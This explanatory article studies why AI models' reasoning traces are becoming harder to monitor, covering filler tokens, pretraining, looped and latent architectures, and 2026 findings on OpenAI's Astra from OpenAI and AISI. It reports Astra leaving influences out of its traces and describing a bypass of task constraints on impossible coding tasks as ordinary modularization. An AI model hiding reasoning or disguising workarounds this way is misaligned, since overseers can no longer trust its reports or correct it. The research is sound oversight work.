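| Hash | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Strategic scheming (numerical answers) | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

On competition mathematics, the gain grew with the amount of filler up to about 500 numbers, as expected if the model used the extra positions to compute. But extra room to compute is unlikely to explain the last row, where just ten numbers lowered Astra's score by 14 points. The altered prompt, which also included a sentence about the filler, probably affected those answers in some other way, and the same could be true of some of the gains. In mathematics, however, the prompt for 10 numbers also contained such a sentence, and most of the improvement came only with longer lists.

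Rows of dots did not help the small Qwen models in the lock task, so the benefit depends on the model as well as the problem. When dots do help a model, its ordinary traces are harder to interpret, because the tokens in a readable sentence also provide positions to compute in, and the model could use them for work that the sentence does not describe.

### Why better pretraining helps

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 10, 2026) studies what makes traces more or less useful to a monitor. It examines two indirect measures, no-CoT ability (how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning) and how much a model can control its trace. Pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text) and some changes to the architecture affected no-CoT ability.

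The study describes the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

If a model gives every token that actually comes next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. If it gives them 1/4, its perplexity is 4. The lower a base model's perplexity, the better it reasoned without a trace. (A base model is one that has been through pretraining but not yet through reinforcement learning.)

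Models probably learn to reason without writing it down because people often write down results without the working. When a textbook states that $27 \times 14 = 378$, a model in pretraining has to predict the product without first writing out 27 times 10 and 27 times 4. It can improve its prediction only by memorizing the result or by doing more of the calculation in its layers. Over trillions of tokens, this puts steady pressure on the model to compute internally. The pressure is weaker in reinforcement learning of the kind used for DeepSeek-R1, because the model can write out its working before it answers.

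Newer models have more control over what their reasoning traces contain when instructed to change them. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this ability.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them, as many do on easy questions. OpenAI still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up. If pretraining is a main cause, this will be hard to avoid, because lower perplexity is also much of what makes a base model useful. A developer can decide not to train on the content of traces, but few would choose to pretrain a worse model. Korbak and colleagues were right to call trace monitoring a "fragile" opportunity in 2025.

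### Looped layers and latent reasoning

Changing a model's architecture is a more direct way to increase unwritten reasoning. Two kinds of design feed results from the upper layers back to the lower ones without passing them through a token.

A looped model runs the same block of layers several times before it chooses a token. If $F$ is the block and $h_0$ the activations that enter it, then

$$h_{j+1} = F(h_j), \qquad j = 0, \dots, k-1,$$

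and only $h_k$ goes on to the output. Mozer and colleagues' story about Fred and his fishing pole shows what this could change. On the first run, the upper layers work out that he has driven to a river bank. On the second, the lower layers can use that result when they process the words that follow. With the cup swaps, a block that had learned to apply one swap could apply $k$ of them in $k$ runs, without needing separate weights for each.

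A model with latent reasoning passes a whole vector of activations to the next step instead of a token. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for $4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ bits, compared with 18 for one of Gemma 3's tokens. A network can't reliably use anywhere near all of those bits, but it no longer has to put a half-finished calculation into words. It could pass on the state of every lock at once, along with a confidence level for each.

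Looped models might be good at state tracking, since recurrent networks learned it more easily than transformers did in experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues and by Siems and colleagues. But those networks were small and trained on narrow tasks. They also update their state from one token to the next, while a looped model repeats its layers at each token. The results therefore don't show how much a large commercial model would gain from looping.

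A looped model still writes every token, so its developer can store the whole trace, but the model can do up to $k$ times as much serial computation between tokens. Latent reasoning produces no text to store, so a researcher would have to study those steps through the activations, with tools such as probes and patching, which so far recover only parts of a computation.

### The dispute over Astra's design

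Astra's results led many researchers to suspect that OpenAI had built in recurrence of this kind. Days after the release, TNW (2026) quoted the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the model seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. OpenAI had not confirmed reports that it might have deliberately accepted less visibility into the model in return for more capability. Kahn's article in *Fortune* covered safety experts' warnings about a novel design. The trade publication Forkast reported that Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, had warned that scaling up opaque recurrence could destroy trace monitoring. According to the same article, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams were also deeply concerned about the decline. Korbak was first author on the 2025 paper about the fragility of trace monitoring and coauthored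 OpenAI's November study.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, objected to how the press had described the model. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and promised to say more. His worry makes sense whatever Astra's design is, because competitors who believe that hidden recurrence produced its results have a reason to build it themselves. Pachocki was also a senior author on the November study, which gives pretraining a large role but lists architectural changes as a second cause.

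The published test results don't distinguish between the two explanations. Astra improved greatly on tasks where each step depends on the previous one, such as lookup chains, and extra depth would have this effect. But ordinary depth could be enough for a chain of ten references, and a better-trained model of the same depth could use its layers more fully. The filler results also suggest that depth was not Astra's only limit, because filler adds no depth.

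What developers can do about unwritten reasoning depends on which explanation is right. If recurrence is responsible, unwritten reasoning could grow very quickly, since a developer can raise the number of loops from one model to the next, but developers could also agree to limit recurrence. If pretraining is responsible, the growth would probably be slower, but developers would have no single design decision to reverse.

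Redwood Research proposes a test that could help without forcing companies to publish their designs. A company would estimate how much a change in architecture or training raises a model's overall capability score, and how much it raises the same score when the model is not allowed to write a trace. Outside reviewers would check the figures. Suppose one change raises both scores by 4 points, while another raises the overall score by 4 and the no-trace score by 12. Both changes improve overall capability equally, but the second moves much more reasoning out of the trace. The proposal depends on measuring ability without a trace well, and models can quickly become too capable for the existing tests, as Astra did.

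### How monitorability declined in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later, its *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had run Guan and colleagues' tests on both models, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor.

When the monitor could read only the trace, it did worse on Astra at most trace lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer traces. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its traces were shorter, more were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra's traces were much shorter than its predecessor's, Astra scored lower on almost every test. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra having less need to put its reasoning into words, which fits the no-CoT results.

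Longer traces did not close the gap on two tests. In one, a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the researchers' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of the change. This resembles the omissions in the hint tests. On impossible coding tasks, Astra's wording also became harder to interpret. In short traces, it often described a workaround as ordinary code modularization, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had been more likely to write that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI notes that this need not be deliberate.

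On some tests, however, the monitor did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol when it could see only actions and final answers. On the Patient Opinion test and one other, the improvement was real, because Astra's answers more often cited what had influenced them. On others, OpenAI traced the difference to the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol. When the monitor could read everything, it generally still did worse on Astra.

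AISI found Astra's raw reasoning mostly understandable but more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models, with more unclear phrases. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that AISI had intended to use for monitoring were missing.

Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon, too, is less monitorable than earlier versions, 凤凰网 reports. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December announcement, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters all the more because developers can't yet guarantee that models behave as intended. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behavior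 that takes long reasoning or is difficult to hide, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations.

### Reading context tracking off a trace

Suppose a model reads the opening list of locks and the four toggle announcements, writes only "archive beta.log" in its trace, and then correctly moves the file. Qwen3-8B mostly acted on the last written value when it wrote no reasoning, so a correct command from a model like that would be poor evidence of tracking. A model that can follow ten references in one pass may well have counted both toggles, but the trace would be the same if it had used the opening value, which is also correct because the toggles cancel out.

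A researcher can tell the two cases apart by deleting the last toggle, so that beta.log is locked when the model has to act. A model that tracks the file will leave it alone, while one that relies on the opening list will still move it. Someone reviewing the record of a finished task usually can't run this test, because it requires changing the history and running the model again.

Mistakes also become harder to explain. In the lock task, the word "again" in some of Qwen3-8B's traces gave Mouseli and Moayedi a clue to why the model moved newly locked files and how they might reword the announcements. If a model made the same mistake without writing down its reasoning, they would see only the wrong command. Rewording the announcements might still help, but they would find no reason in the trace to try it.

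Written updates remain more useful when the history is long or the order of events matters. Astra's low scores on some puzzles show that it still can't work out everything at once, and a model that has dropped old announcements from its context needs a written state to continue from. Readers can at least compare each state recorded in the trace with the events before it. If a file has changed only once or twice, the model may record nothing, even though missing a single toggle is enough to make it move a locked file.
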